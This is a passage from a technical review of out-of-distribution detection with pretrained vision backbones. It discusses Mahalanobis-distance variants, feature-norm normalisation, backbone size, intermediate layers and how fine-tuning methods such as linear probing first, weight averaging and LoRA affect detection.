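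log λ_i ≈ a + s · i

Since the variances are in decreasing order, s is negative, and |s| is larger when the decline is steeper. With |s| = 0.01, each variance is about 1% smaller than the one before, so over 768 directions the largest is about 2,100 times the smallest. With |s| = 0.005, the largest is only about 46 times the smallest. A steep slope means that images within a class differ mostly in a few directions.

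Multiplying the average local dimension m by |s| gives a single number that can be computed without OOD images. Janiak and colleagues found that this product tracked FPR95 across backbones for all three Mahalanobis variants, with detection better where the product was lower. Their explanation is that the two properties compensate for each other. If images vary locally in only a few ways, classes must be compact for detection to work, but a richer local structure gives OOD images more ways to deviate, so classes can be looser.

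This explains why there is a trade-off but not its direction. In the paper's terms, compact classes have a steep slope, which raises the product. A second part of the analysis gives a better reason to prefer a flat spectrum. It splits the Mahalanobis distance into two factors, the squared ordinary distance from the class mean and a "stretch" that depends on the direction of the displacement.

Suppose two ID images lie at a distance of 1 from their class mean in a space with two directions. One has 1% of its squared displacement in the second direction, and the other has 5%. If the variances are 1 and 0.01, the squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.99/1 + 0.01/0.01 = 1.99 and 0.95/1 + 0.05/0.01 = 5.95. If the second variance is 0.25 instead, the squared distances are 1.03 and 1.15. A steep spectrum can thus give very different scores to two similar ID images. Accepting both requires a higher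 threshold, which also accepts more OOD images.

The relationship between the product and FPR95 is a correlation across models. Many of these models share an architecture, a family or pretraining data, so they are not independent observations. Families with a low product may detect well for some other reason. Nobody trained two otherwise identical backbones to have different products and then compared how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

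### The length of feature vectors

Müller and Hein compared two classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21k and found that the more accurate one was much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs with the Mahalanobis distance. SwinV2, a transformer that processes images in local windows, had an accuracy of 87.1% on ImageNet and an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO. A Vision Transformer trained with AugReg, a carefully chosen combination of image alterations and regularisation, had an accuracy of 84.5% and an FPR95 of 31.3%.

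The two networks differed in the lengths of their feature vectors, also called norms. Because high-dimensional Gaussian samples lie in a thin shell, nearly all the features of a class with mean μ and covariance Σ should have a length close to

√(total variance + ‖μ‖²)

where the total variance is the sum of the variances in all directions. Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians that the detector had fitted to SwinV2 and compared them with the real features. The real lengths varied much more, both within classes and between them. With the AugReg transformer, the lengths behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

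Varying lengths also undermine the assumption that all classes have the same covariance. Suppose one class has features with an average length of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5 along its mean direction, while another has an average length of 40 and a standard deviation of 6. If the classes are equally large, their shared variance for length is (0.25 + 36)/2 = 18.1, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.3. An OOD image with the direction of the first class and a length of 13 is six of that class's own standard deviations from the mean but only 0.7 of the shared ones, so the detector accepts it. The detector may also reject ordinary images from the second class, because an image 12 units from that class's mean is two of the class's own standard deviations away but 2.8 of the shared ones.

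In SwinV2, images with long feature vectors received high unfamiliarity scores and images with short ones received low scores, whether they were ID or OOD. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the OOD features and got worse when they shortened them. Since only the length changed, this is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that feature length affects detection.

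The effect also explains some failures on simple images. A plain black or single-colour image activates a network weakly and so produces short feature vectors, which the detector misclassifies as familiar. The Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 10 of 17 tests with such synthetic images for SwinV2, and on 14 of the 17 for a CLIP-based classifier.

A short feature vector does not reliably indicate an unfamiliar input, however. Sun and colleagues observed shorter vectors for OOD images, but Müller and Hein found that OOD features can also be longer than ID ones in ready-made pretrained models. Anyone using length alone to detect OOD inputs would need to know which pattern the backbone follows.

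### Projection to the unit sphere

Mahalanobis++, the remedy that Müller and Hein propose, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distance. All vectors then have length 1 and differ only in direction. Vectors of constant length cannot be exactly Gaussian, but they fit the Gaussian model better than vectors whose lengths vary widely.

For SwinV2, the projection halved a measure of how much the variances of individual classes deviated from the shared ones, from 0.26 to 0.12. For the AugReg transformer, the measure was 0.05 both before and after. The consequences for detection on ImageNet, averaged over the same five OOD sets that Janiak and colleagues used, were as follows:

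| Classifier | FPR95, original features | FPR95, unit length |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2, base size | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a convolutional network), large | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained by comparing images | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50 trained on labels in the usual way | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Vision Transformer with AugReg, base size | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Average of 44 classifiers | 42.5% | 34.9% |

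The projection helped 41 of the 44 classifiers. On NINCO alone, the average FPR95 fell further, from 53.8% to 42.9%. For the three classifiers that the paper examines in detail, the projection eliminated all failures on synthetic images. For SwinV2, false alarms also spread from 634 to 728 of the 1,000 classes, as one would expect if the shared covariance had become a better fit for classes it previously penalised.

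Two of the three exceptions were AugReg transformers, whose feature vectors already varied in length about as much as a Gaussian model predicts. Normalising them could not improve the Gaussian fit much and may have removed useful information. These two exceptions support the explanation. The ordinary ResNet-50 is harder to explain, especially since the projection improved its result on NINCO.

### Between the original features and the unit sphere

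Janiak and colleagues treat the projection as one setting of an adjustable transformation,

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

which leaves the direction unchanged and turns a length of ‖z‖ into ‖z‖^(1 − β). The vector (3, 4) has length 5. The second vector in this table, (12, 16), has the same direction but is four times as long:

| β | (3, 4) becomes | Its length | (12, 16) becomes | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
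| 0 | (3, 4) | 5 | (12, 16) | 20 |
| 0.5 | (1.34, 1.79) | 2.24 | (2.68, 3.58) | 4.47 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

At β = 0 nothing changes, at β = 0.5 the second vector is twice as long as the first, and at β = 1 the two are identical. Negative values increase the difference; for example, β = −1 gives lengths of 25 and 400. Values above 1 reverse the order, so the longer vector becomes the shorter one.

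An intermediate β can be useful if differences in length contain some information but are large enough to spoil the fit. Janiak and colleagues tried 17 values from −2 to 2 and found that the best one varied widely between backbones and between OOD sets. Finding it requires OOD images, which an engineer normally doesn't have, so they propose choosing β from ID data alone. They compute the product of local dimension and spectral slope for every β and pick the β at the most pronounced turning point of the resulting curve.

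The gain is small. Averaged over twelve ImageNet classifiers, FPR95 was 37.2% with the original features, 36.0% on the unit sphere and 35.3% with the chosen β. For the relative distance, the figures were 37.2%, 36.1% and 35.8%. The chosen β can also make detection worse, as it did for a large EVA02 model outside this group, where FPR95 rose from 37.0% with the original features to 40.2%. The unit sphere helped much less here than in Müller and Hein's comparison, probably in part because these backbones did not include SwinV2 or ConvNeXt networks, many of which benefited greatly from it.

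The selection rule also shows the limits of the correlation across models. Backbones with a lower product detect better, but when β varies within one backbone, the product usually peaks at an intermediate value, and the rule then picks the β that maximises it. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a relationship between models need not hold when β changes within one model. An engineer could therefore use the product as a rough guide when comparing backbones, but could not expect to improve a given backbone by lowering the product.

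A more detailed formula, fitted for each model, used local dimension, slope and the spectrum's departure from a straight line to predict how much the scores of ID images vary as β changes. The median rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.54, with an interquartile range of 0.67, so the formula worked well for some models and poorly for others. Geometry explains much of the difference between backbones, but no short list of numbers yet describes it completely.

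### Detection with larger backbones

If the geometry of the feature space is favourable enough, the choice of detector might matter less. Barkley and colleagues investigated this using three sizes of DINOv3, with frozen backbones and no class labels. They compared the global Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, their diffusion-based method, which can detect gaps in the feature distribution that a single Gaussian misses.

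The ID data were ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and the near-OOD sets were SSB-hard and NINCO. The average AUROC rose steeply with size:

| Frozen backbone | Global Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 70.7% | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
| DINOv3, base | 79.7% | 83.4% | 3.7 points |
| DINOv3, large | 88.7% | 88.2% | 0.5 points |

The simple detector was clearly better with the small model, ReSCOPED was ahead with the medium model, and the two were almost equal with the large model. Barkley and colleagues conclude that larger backbones make the relevant structure available to both kinds of detector, so an engineer gains little from using the more elaborate detector. The scores are still well below 100%, so the detectors did not become almost equal merely because the test was too easy.

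With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, detection of CIFAR-100 images also improved, with the global distance's score rising from 86.4% to 92.3% and then 97.0%. But its score on house numbers fell slightly, from 99.7% to 99.0% and then 98.3%. When CIFAR-100 was the ID data and CIFAR-10 the near-OOD set, ReSCOPED on the large model reached 94.3%, close to the 96% that Fort and colleagues obtained in 2021 by fine-tuning with labels.

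The results cover only three sizes of one model family and have no error bars. They show that frozen features can support good near-OOD detection and that, within this family, the larger models did better on the hard sets, but they are not enough to predict how a fourth size would perform. Size is also confounded with other factors. Larger Vision Transformers compute longer feature vectors, and Barkley and colleagues do not describe how the training of the three models differed.

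In a comparison of base-sized DINO models, the global distance separated CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 76.1% for the first DINO, 82.9% for DINOv2 and 99.0% for DINOv3. DINOv2 was best at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, with 95.2%, against 89.5% for the first DINO and 92.3% for DINOv3. The training procedure can thus matter as much as the number of parameters.

Results from other model families support an effect of size, provided the detector suits the features. With the plain Mahalanobis distance, Müller and Hein's comparison found an FPR95 of 32.5%, 25.0% and 27.8% for three sizes of ConvNeXtV2 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, from smallest to largest, so the largest model seemed worse than the middle one. Projecting the features onto the unit sphere removed the variation in length that had hidden the largest model's advantage, and the figures became 28.6%, 21.0%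 and 18.8%.

The shrinking gap between detectors is less certain to generalise, because it concerns only two methods. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances still differed by 23 points on Adaloglou and colleagues' largest CLIP model, so a large backbone does not make every reasonable detector equally good.

### Collapsed classes

Training on labels tends to draw the features of each class together. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all training images of a class have the same features and the class means are equally far apart. Collapse could help detection, since almost any deviation from such tight classes would be noticeable, but it could also harm detection if unfamiliar images get the same features as a known class, as the bicycle did in the toy network that had learned only wheels.

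Evidence on which effect prevails is limited. Müller and Hein cite a 2023 study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus, who found that normalising features during both training and testing improved detection and suggested that early neural collapse might be the reason. In the comparison of 44 classifiers, NECO, a score designed around neural collapse, had an average FPR95 of 46.0%, compared with 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the same distance on the unit sphere. On SwinV2, though, NECO's FPR95 was 28.9%, compared with 41.6% for the plain distance. A score built on collapse can work well on some backbones, but the comparison doesn't measure how far each one had collapsed.

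### Information in earlier layers

Nearly all these results use features from the last layer. If that layer has discarded a distinction, an earlier one may still contain it. Lee and colleagues' original Mahalanobis detector and GRAM both combine several layers for this or similar reasons. Guglielmo and Masana (2025) report in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* that intermediate layers are often more informative than the logits, but caution that this may depend on whether the shift is semantic or covariate.

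In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined this question in pretrained vision models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. They passed each layer's features through the network's own final head or projection and computed a confidence score. For CLIP, the score was the largest softmax probability when the image was compared with the names of the ID classes. The method required no training.

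Taken alone, earlier layers rarely detect unfamiliar inputs better than the last one. This doesn't prove that they contain less information, because the final head was trained on the last layer's features and may not work well on features from other layers. A distance computed directly on an earlier layer would avoid this mismatch.

Averaging the scores of several layers worked better, with three to six layers usually giving the largest gain. To choose them without OOD data, Meza De la Jara and colleagues computed the combined scores of ID images for many sets of layers, always including the last. They then selected the set whose scores were most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram. With ImageNet as the ID data, the average FPR95 over four OOD sets changed as follows:

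| CLIP model | Last layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.3% | 30.7% |
| ResNet (RN50x4) | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 37.2% | 37.1% |

AUROC for near-OOD detection also rose, from 73.5% to 81.0% on NINCO and from 62.7% to 70.4% on SSB-hard. Using the earlier features added little computing time because the network computes them anyway.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute the gain to a combination of diversity and agreement between layers. Layers of the smaller CLIP models had considerably different features but often predicted the same class, so each could add evidence consistent with the others. In networks trained on labels, neighbouring layers were more redundant, and early layers gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes. SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model, did not show CLIP's pattern, so training on captions is not enough to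 produce it.

The selection rule is less well supported. Choosing layers at random performed similarly on average, although the results varied more. The gain was also uneven across OOD sets. With ViT-B/16, FPR95 on textures fell from 57% to 26%, but on SUN, a collection of scenes, it rose from 37% to 46%. With ViT-B/32, FPR95 on SUN fell from 41% to 29%. Even two closely related CLIP models can therefore store useful information about the same unfamiliar images in different layers.

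## Does fine-tuning help or harm detection?

Fine-tuning changes the features that a detector relies on, using only examples of the task's own classes. This may separate those classes more clearly from other inputs, or it may damage what the network learned about them during pretraining. Researchers have found both effects, and which one occurs depends on the quality of the pretrained features, the learning rate and the detection score.

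### Feature distortion

The best-known argument for harm concerns accuracy on shifted inputs, and comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Fine-tuning usually starts with a pretrained backbone and a head with random weights, then trains both at once. Kumar and colleagues analysed this in a simple network whose backbone and head are both linear:

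1. The random head makes large errors on the task data, and gradient descent reduces them by changing the head and the backbone together.
2. The gradient for the backbone is built from the training inputs. It changes the backbone's response along directions in which those inputs vary, but not along directions perpendicular to all of them.
3. Training stops when the head fits the changed features of the task data.
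4. A shifted input that varies in a perpendicular direction still produces the old response in that direction. The head was fitted to the new features, so its output is wrong.

For example, let an input consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and let the correct output be 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained backbone computes the feature x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. A linear probe keeps the feature and learns a head weight of 2, which gives the correct output for every input.

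Fine-tuning can change the feature's weight on x₁ but not on x₂. If the head weight starts at 0 and training takes very small steps, the feature becomes 1.60x₁ + x₂ and the head weight becomes 1.25. (Such training keeps the square of the head weight minus the square of the weight on x₁ at its initial value, here −1, and the two weights must multiply to 2.) The output is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct for all the training data but more than a third too low for the input (0, 1).

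Stopping earlier would not help, because the head weight rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if the pretrained features are good enough and the shifted inputs vary in directions absent from the training data, the error on shifted inputs stays above a fixed positive bound throughout fine-tuning.

### Training the head first

The remedy is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from that head. In the example, the head starts at 2, so the error is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Real features are imperfect, so fine-tuning still changes them, but by less because it starts from smaller errors.

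Kumar and colleagues tested the three procedures on ten distribution shifts, using ResNet-50 networks and a CLIP model. The table gives the two averages and three of the shifts:

| Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Head first, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data, average accuracy | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Ten shifted test sets, average accuracy | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Trained on sketches, tested on other styles (DomainNet) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
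| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on STL, another photograph collection | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on a near-replica of its test set | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

The linear probe beat ordinary fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets, and the two exceptions were near-replicas of the original test data. Even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose the learning rate and the stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the linear probe.

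They also measured how far the features moved. In one task, the model sorted animals into 17 groups and was tested on different kinds of animal from those in training, such as brown bears instead of black bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Training the head first reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. The ID features moved more than the shifted ones, which agrees with the theory, but the first two distances are close, whereas in the linear model the response along a perpendicular direction does not move. Distortion of the kind in the example may therefore explain only part of what happens in deep networks.

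Fine-tuning can also win under a large shift if the pretrained features are poor. On the animal task, a weaker pretrained network reached 71% on shifted images with fine-tuning and 66% with a linear probe. A similar explanation may apply to *FiSeR* (2026), which concerns the detection of AI-generated images. Fine-tuning improved AUROC on new datasets for every backbone tested, perhaps because general-purpose features had little reason to record the traces that image generators leave. (AUROC here measures how well a model separates generated images from real ones, so it is not a measure of OOD detection.)

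In *Beyond Classification* (2026), a ResNet-50 was best at finding dividing cells in tissue images like those it had trained on, but a frozen pathology foundation model was slightly better on images from another domain. The foundation model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.735 there, compared with 0.719 for the ResNet-50. The two networks differ in much more than whether their weights were frozen, so this is weak evidence that fine-tuning harms performance on new domains.

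### From accuracy to detection

The "out-of-distribution" images in Kumar and colleagues' experiments still belong to the task's classes. They differ from the training images through covariate shift or show new subtypes of a known class, so a detector should normally accept them. The experiments therefore do not measure whether fine-tuning makes an unknown class harder to detect.

Feature distortion could help or harm detection. Suppose one feature is 1.0 for pickup trucks and 1.2 for an automobile, and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 raises the trucks' value to 3.0. If the automobile's value stays at 1.2, its distance from the trucks grows from 0.2 to 1.8, and a distance score can detect it more easily. If its value also rises to 3.0, the distance falls to zero and the score can't detect it. The training data contain no automobiles, so the training loss does not directly favour either result.

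Under the first possibility, a sketch of a pickup truck might also stay behind, as the automobile did, and a detector would then wrongly reject it. Engineers therefore have to measure separately how well a detector identifies unknown classes and how well it accepts shifted ID images.

### Nearly 300 Vision Transformers

In direct measurements, fine-tuning often helps detection, as it did for the plain Mahalanobis distance in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Müller and Hein (2024) studied the effect on a much larger scale in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, with 296 Vision Transformers and ImageNet as the task.

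The study used models that other researchers had already trained. Of these, 222 were first trained on labelled images, from either ImageNet-21k or ImageNet alone, with different image alterations, dropout and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). Their developers then fine-tuned them on ImageNet at a learning rate (which controls the size of each change to the weights) of either 0.01 or 0.03. The other 74 were fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

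Müller and Hein tested each model on NINCO and on synthetic images, such as noise, that any detector should reject. For 27 of the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, they also measured the Mahalanobis distance before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the FPR95 on NINCO for all 27, at both learning rates. It ranged from 38.6% to 86.8% before fine-tuning and from 28.5% to 52.3% afterwards.

Results on the noise images were much less consistent. These two networks had the same image alterations and no dropout, and differed only in the weight decay used in pretraining:

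| Weight decay in pretraining | Stage | ImageNet accuracy | FPR95, NINCO | FPR95, noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Before fine-tuning | – | 41.9% | 71.5% |
| 0.1 | Fine-tuned at 0.01 | 84.5% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | Fine-tuned at 0.03 | 83.9% | 34.1% | 48.1% |
| 0.03 | Before fine-tuning | – | 58.9% | 94.5% |
| 0.03 | Fine-tuned at 0.01 | 84.3% | 36.3% | 47.5% |
| 0.03 | Fine-tuned at 0.03 | 84.0% | 36.3% | 53.8% |

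Müller and Hein report that the error on noise images never fell below 30% at the higher learning rate, although their detailed results include one exception at 27.5%. For four networks, the error at this rate was higher than before fine-tuning. At the lower rate, the error was 1% or less for all 14 networks with the larger weight decay, but for only 5 of the 13 with the smaller one. Accuracy usually differed by less than a percentage point between the two rates, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

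Müller and Hein suggest that larger weight decay gives the feature space a helpful structure during pretraining, and that a small learning rate preserves it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because all 27 networks had an error of at least 46% on the noise images before fine-tuning. The ability to reject those images with the Mahalanobis distance must have developed during fine-tuning.

The failure also depends on the score. With the maximum logit, the same networks had an FPR95 of at most 2.3% on the noise images at either learning rate. But the maximum logit was worse on NINCO, with an FPR95 between 43% and 62%, and its better results there usually came from the higher learning rate. A learning rate tuned for one score could therefore be the wrong choice for the other.

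CLIP-based models did poorly with distance scores even after fine-tuning on ImageNet, with FPR95 commonly above 90%. The maximum logit worked best for them, and many had no errors on the noise images. Müller and Hein attribute this to CLIP's training objective, which compares the directions of feature vectors and ignores their lengths. *Mahalanobis++* worked well on a CLIP-based classifier, which fits this explanation and suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the score and the features.

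### Frozen backbones in 2026

Newer backbones need fine-tuning less. Barkley and colleagues tested a frozen large DINOv3 model (DINOv3-L), which scored 94.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, nearly matching Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned transformer from 2021. Müller and Hein found that fine-tuning always helped on NINCO, but the two results are compatible because the studies used different backbones, data and detectors.

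DINOv3-L is several times as large as the base-sized Vision Transformers that Müller and Hein tested, and it was trained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Even at the same size, DINOv3 did better than an ordinary Vision Transformer when used with Barkley and colleagues' ReSCOPED detector. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the detector scored 91.9% with the base-sized DINOv3 model and 75.9% with the ordinary one.

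Fine-tuning also improves detection less when the pretrained features are better. Among Müller and Hein's 27 networks, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate raised AUROC on NINCO from 92.4% to 94.3% for the network that started with the highest score, and from 74% to 92.5% for the one that started with the lowest. If this pattern extends to DINOv3-L, fine-tuning would add little, though a ceiling near 95% would produce the same pattern for any method.

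The choice of test data also matters, as the gap between frozen and fine-tuned features appears larger on NINCO than on CIFAR. The frozen DINOv3-L scored 91% on NINCO with 200 ImageNet classes as the ID data. The best of Müller and Hein's fine-tuned networks, though smaller, scored between 94% and 95% with all 1,000 classes.

The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance understates how well frozen features can detect out-of-distribution inputs. In experiments by Ren and colleagues and by Adaloglou and colleagues, the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better on the same frozen features. Some of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning may therefore come from making the features suit a particular detection score.

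Barkley and colleagues compared their frozen models with published figures for other networks that had been fine-tuned. They show that frozen features can now do about as well as fine-tuned features did in 2021, but they don't rule out that fine-tuning DINOv3-L would improve it further. To find out, researchers would need to test the same backbone before and after fine-tuning.

### The Torino benchmark

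*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi, 2024) makes such a comparison with several backbones, including DINOv2. Its benchmark uses five image collections, showing textures, aerial views, scenes, car models and common objects, and randomly splits the classes of each collection into ID and OOD halves. For instance, a detector might have 98 car models as its ID classes and need to reject the other 98. Because ID and OOD images come from the same collection, a detector cannot tell them apart by differences in appearance between collections.

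A second track also changes the style. The detector sees ID examples in five styles, such as paintings and sketches, and must detect new classes in a sixth. It should accept known classes even though their style is new. The researchers also ran the common test of ImageNet against four other collections, which they consider far-OOD. For DINOv2, the results were:

| Test | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned |
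|---|---|---|
| New classes, familiar style | 79.8% | 88.6% |
| New classes, new style | 71.3% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet against four other collections | 92.5% | 90.4% |

(The first two rows use nearest-neighbour distances, with features scaled to unit length after fine-tuning. The third gives the best result from several scores.)

Fine-tuning gave a clear advantage when the style was familiar. A network trained on 98 car models has to learn the small differences between cars, and some of the same features can probably distinguish the other 98. When ImageNet was tested against other collections, fine-tuning made detection worse, raising the best FPR95 from 31.6% to 41.6%. Müller and Hein's networks had all improved on NINCO, but they had different pretraining and faced harder OOD images.

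With a new style, fine-tuning improved AUROC by 3.5 points but worsened FPR95, which rose from 80.8% to 83.2%. Cappio Borlino and colleagues plotted the scores and found that fine-tuning had moved the peaks of the ID and OOD distributions apart, which improved most pairwise comparisons. But the full ranges of the two distributions had become more alike, and some ID images now scored as very unfamiliar. Accepting 95% of ID images therefore required a looser threshold, which also accepted more OOD images.

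Fine-tuning also reduced the advantage of large pretraining sets. Without fine-tuning, the best result with a large pretraining set exceeded the best with ordinary ImageNet pretraining by up to 10 AUROC points. After fine-tuning, the difference was below 6 points. But fine-tuning took more compute, because each fine-tuned method needed 48 training runs to cover the benchmark, while a frozen method used the same network throughout.

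Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks can combine some of their strengths. Cappio Borlino and colleagues gave each network equal weight, following a method called WiSE-FT:

averaged weights = 0.5 × original weights + 0.5 × fine-tuned weights

For DINOv2, the method raised AUROC from 74.8% to 78.6% with a new style and from 88.6% to 89.1% with a familiar one. It made detection considerably worse for smaller networks pretrained only on ImageNet. The method requires almost nothing more once both networks exist, but an engineer would need to test it on the specific backbone.

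### Low-rank adaptation

An engineer can also limit how much fine-tuning changes the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each of some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank-4 correction has 6,144 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix.

The evidence is mixed on whether training only a small number of weights preserves pretrained features. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) adapted models to ImageNet and tested their features on five other classification tasks. LoRA preserved the earlier knowledge best of the methods compared. As the share of trainable weights rose from 1% to 10%, every method lost accuracy on shifted images and gained accuracy on ID images, with LoRA changing the least.

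By contrast, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2025 study of language models by Shuttleworth and colleagues, which found that LoRA adds new directions to the weights, nearly perpendicular to the pretrained ones, and that these directions cause forgetting. A correction with few parameters can therefore still disturb the model's features.

Few studies measure detection after LoRA, and the available figures do not settle whether LoRA is better than full fine-tuning. In *EulerLoRA* (2026), a network adapted to CIFAR-10 with ordinary LoRA detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.0% and an FPR95 of 49.3%. Randomly varying the rank of the correction during training and testing improved these to 94.4% and 41.6%. *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) reports that a language model adapted with ordinary LoRA to classify film reviews had an AUROC of 84% on far-OOD text but only 62% on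 near-OOD text.

*TrustLoRA* (2025) uses low-rank corrections for a different purpose, to train a network to detect its own likely failures. A rank of 2 or 4 was enough. However, the method also trains on extra outlier images, so its results don't show how LoRA affects detection when the engineer has only the task's data.

### What to check after adapting a model

After changing a backbone's weights, an engineer must recompute everything the detector derived from the old features, including the class means, the covariance, any stored feature vectors and the threshold. The engineer should also keep the frozen backbone as a baseline, preferably testing it with more than one detection score, because a poor match between the frozen features and a single score can look like a reason to fine-tune.

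The test images should include several kinds of input, because success on one kind does not guarantee success on another:

- Near-OOD images from classes that resemble the task's own.
- Noise and single-colour images, which an engineer can generate in minutes and which would have exposed the failures at the higher learning rate.
- Known classes in new styles or conditions, to measure false alarms as well as accuracy.

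Measuring the effect of fine-tuning on detection requires both AUROC and FPR95, since fine-tuning can improve one and worsen the other. If detection has become worse, a lower learning rate is the obvious first fix to try, given Müller and Hein's results. The next options are training the head before the full model or averaging the weights. There is strong evidence that training the head first helps accuracy under distribution shift, but its effect on detection still has to be measured.

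The checks also need repeating when the list of classes changes. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that image-text models tuned on one set of classes did worse on classes absent from the tuning data. An engineer who adds automobiles to the running example's 100 classes would therefore have to test the detector again, even if the backbone stays the same.

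## Is an input outside the task also unfamiliar to the pretrained model?

A sharp photograph of an automobile can fall outside the training distribution of a CIFAR-100 head, even though similar photographs are common in the web data used to pretrain the backbone. Users of a web application are likely to submit such photographs, and a larger pretraining set covers more of them.

### Photographs that resemble the pretraining data

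Miyai and colleagues measured how well detectors catch these PT-OOD inputs. They point out that earlier studies of pretrained networks, including the one by Fort and colleagues, had fine-tuned the whole network and used OOD images that looked quite different from the pretraining data. Miyai and colleagues used linear probes instead of full fine-tuning.

The main backbones had all learned from ImageNet-1K, either with labels or with one of five self-supervised methods, which train a network to relate altered versions of the same image without using labels. The PT-OOD images came from ImageNet-30, a set of photographs from 30 ImageNet classes. The backbones had learned from other photographs of these classes, but not from the test photographs themselves, and the researchers removed any classes that overlapped with the task. With CIFAR-100 as the task and the maximum softmax probability as the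 score, the results were:

| Backbone | Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 as OOD | AUROC, ImageNet-30 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 76.5% | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 76.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S (a small Vision Transformer) | Labels | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
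| ViT-S | iBOT | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| ViT-S | DINO | 76.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% |

The seven backbones' detection scores are within 7 points of each other on the small CIFAR-10 images but spread over 40 points on the ImageNet photographs, where MoCo v2 does no better than chance. Classification accuracy does not show which backbones will detect poorly, since iBOT has the most accurate classifier in the table and one of the worst detectors.

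Other logit-based scores did not solve the problem. With the energy score, the AUROC rose to 90.4% for the label-pretrained ResNet-50 but fell to 34.9% for MoCo v2, so the ImageNet photograph scored as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 image in about two pairs out of three. DICE, which ignores the less important weights of the head, reached 96.7% with SwAV but only 63.7% with MoCo v2. With a three-layer head instead of a single layer, MoCo v2 still reached only 49.1%.

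### Scattered features

Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how each kind of pretraining arranges the photographs in feature space. Training on labels pulls images of the same class together, so the photographs of an ImageNet class form a compact group that can lie away from the regions where the CIFAR-100 head is confident. Self-supervised training keeps individual images distinct, so the photographs scatter and some land where the head confidently predicts "turtle" or "bus".

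This account is plausible but incomplete. A linear head divides the whole feature space among its classes, so a compact group also falls in some class's region. If the head is confident there, the detector would miss the whole group. The researchers illustrate their explanation with a drawing of the decision regions, but the drawing does not establish where the groups lie. The label-pretrained backbones were also trained with a newer recipe that included stronger image alterations, so labels were not the only difference.

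A further test does support the role of labels. Miyai and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the task and tested two collections that look like ImageNet but contain none of its 1,000 classes: iNaturalist (plants and animals) and SUN (scenes). The label-pretrained ResNet-50 scored 95.8% on ImageNet-30 but 87.3% and 89.9% on these two. SwAV scored 81.1% on ImageNet-30, and 87.5% and 88.7% on the other two. Most of the advantage of labels over SwAV therefore disappeared when the OOD classes were not among those the backbone had been trained to classify. MoCo v2 remained well behind on both collections.

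CLIP had the same weakness when used with a linear head. On CIFAR-100 against ImageNet-30, its base-sized Vision Transformer scored 68.0%, compared with 93.4% for a label-pretrained network of the same size. An open version of CLIP trained on about two billion image-text pairs scored 73.5%. Miyai and colleagues treat most natural photographs as PT-OOD for CLIP, given the 400 million web images it learned from. This assumption is reasonable, though with so much data it is hard to separate familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones.

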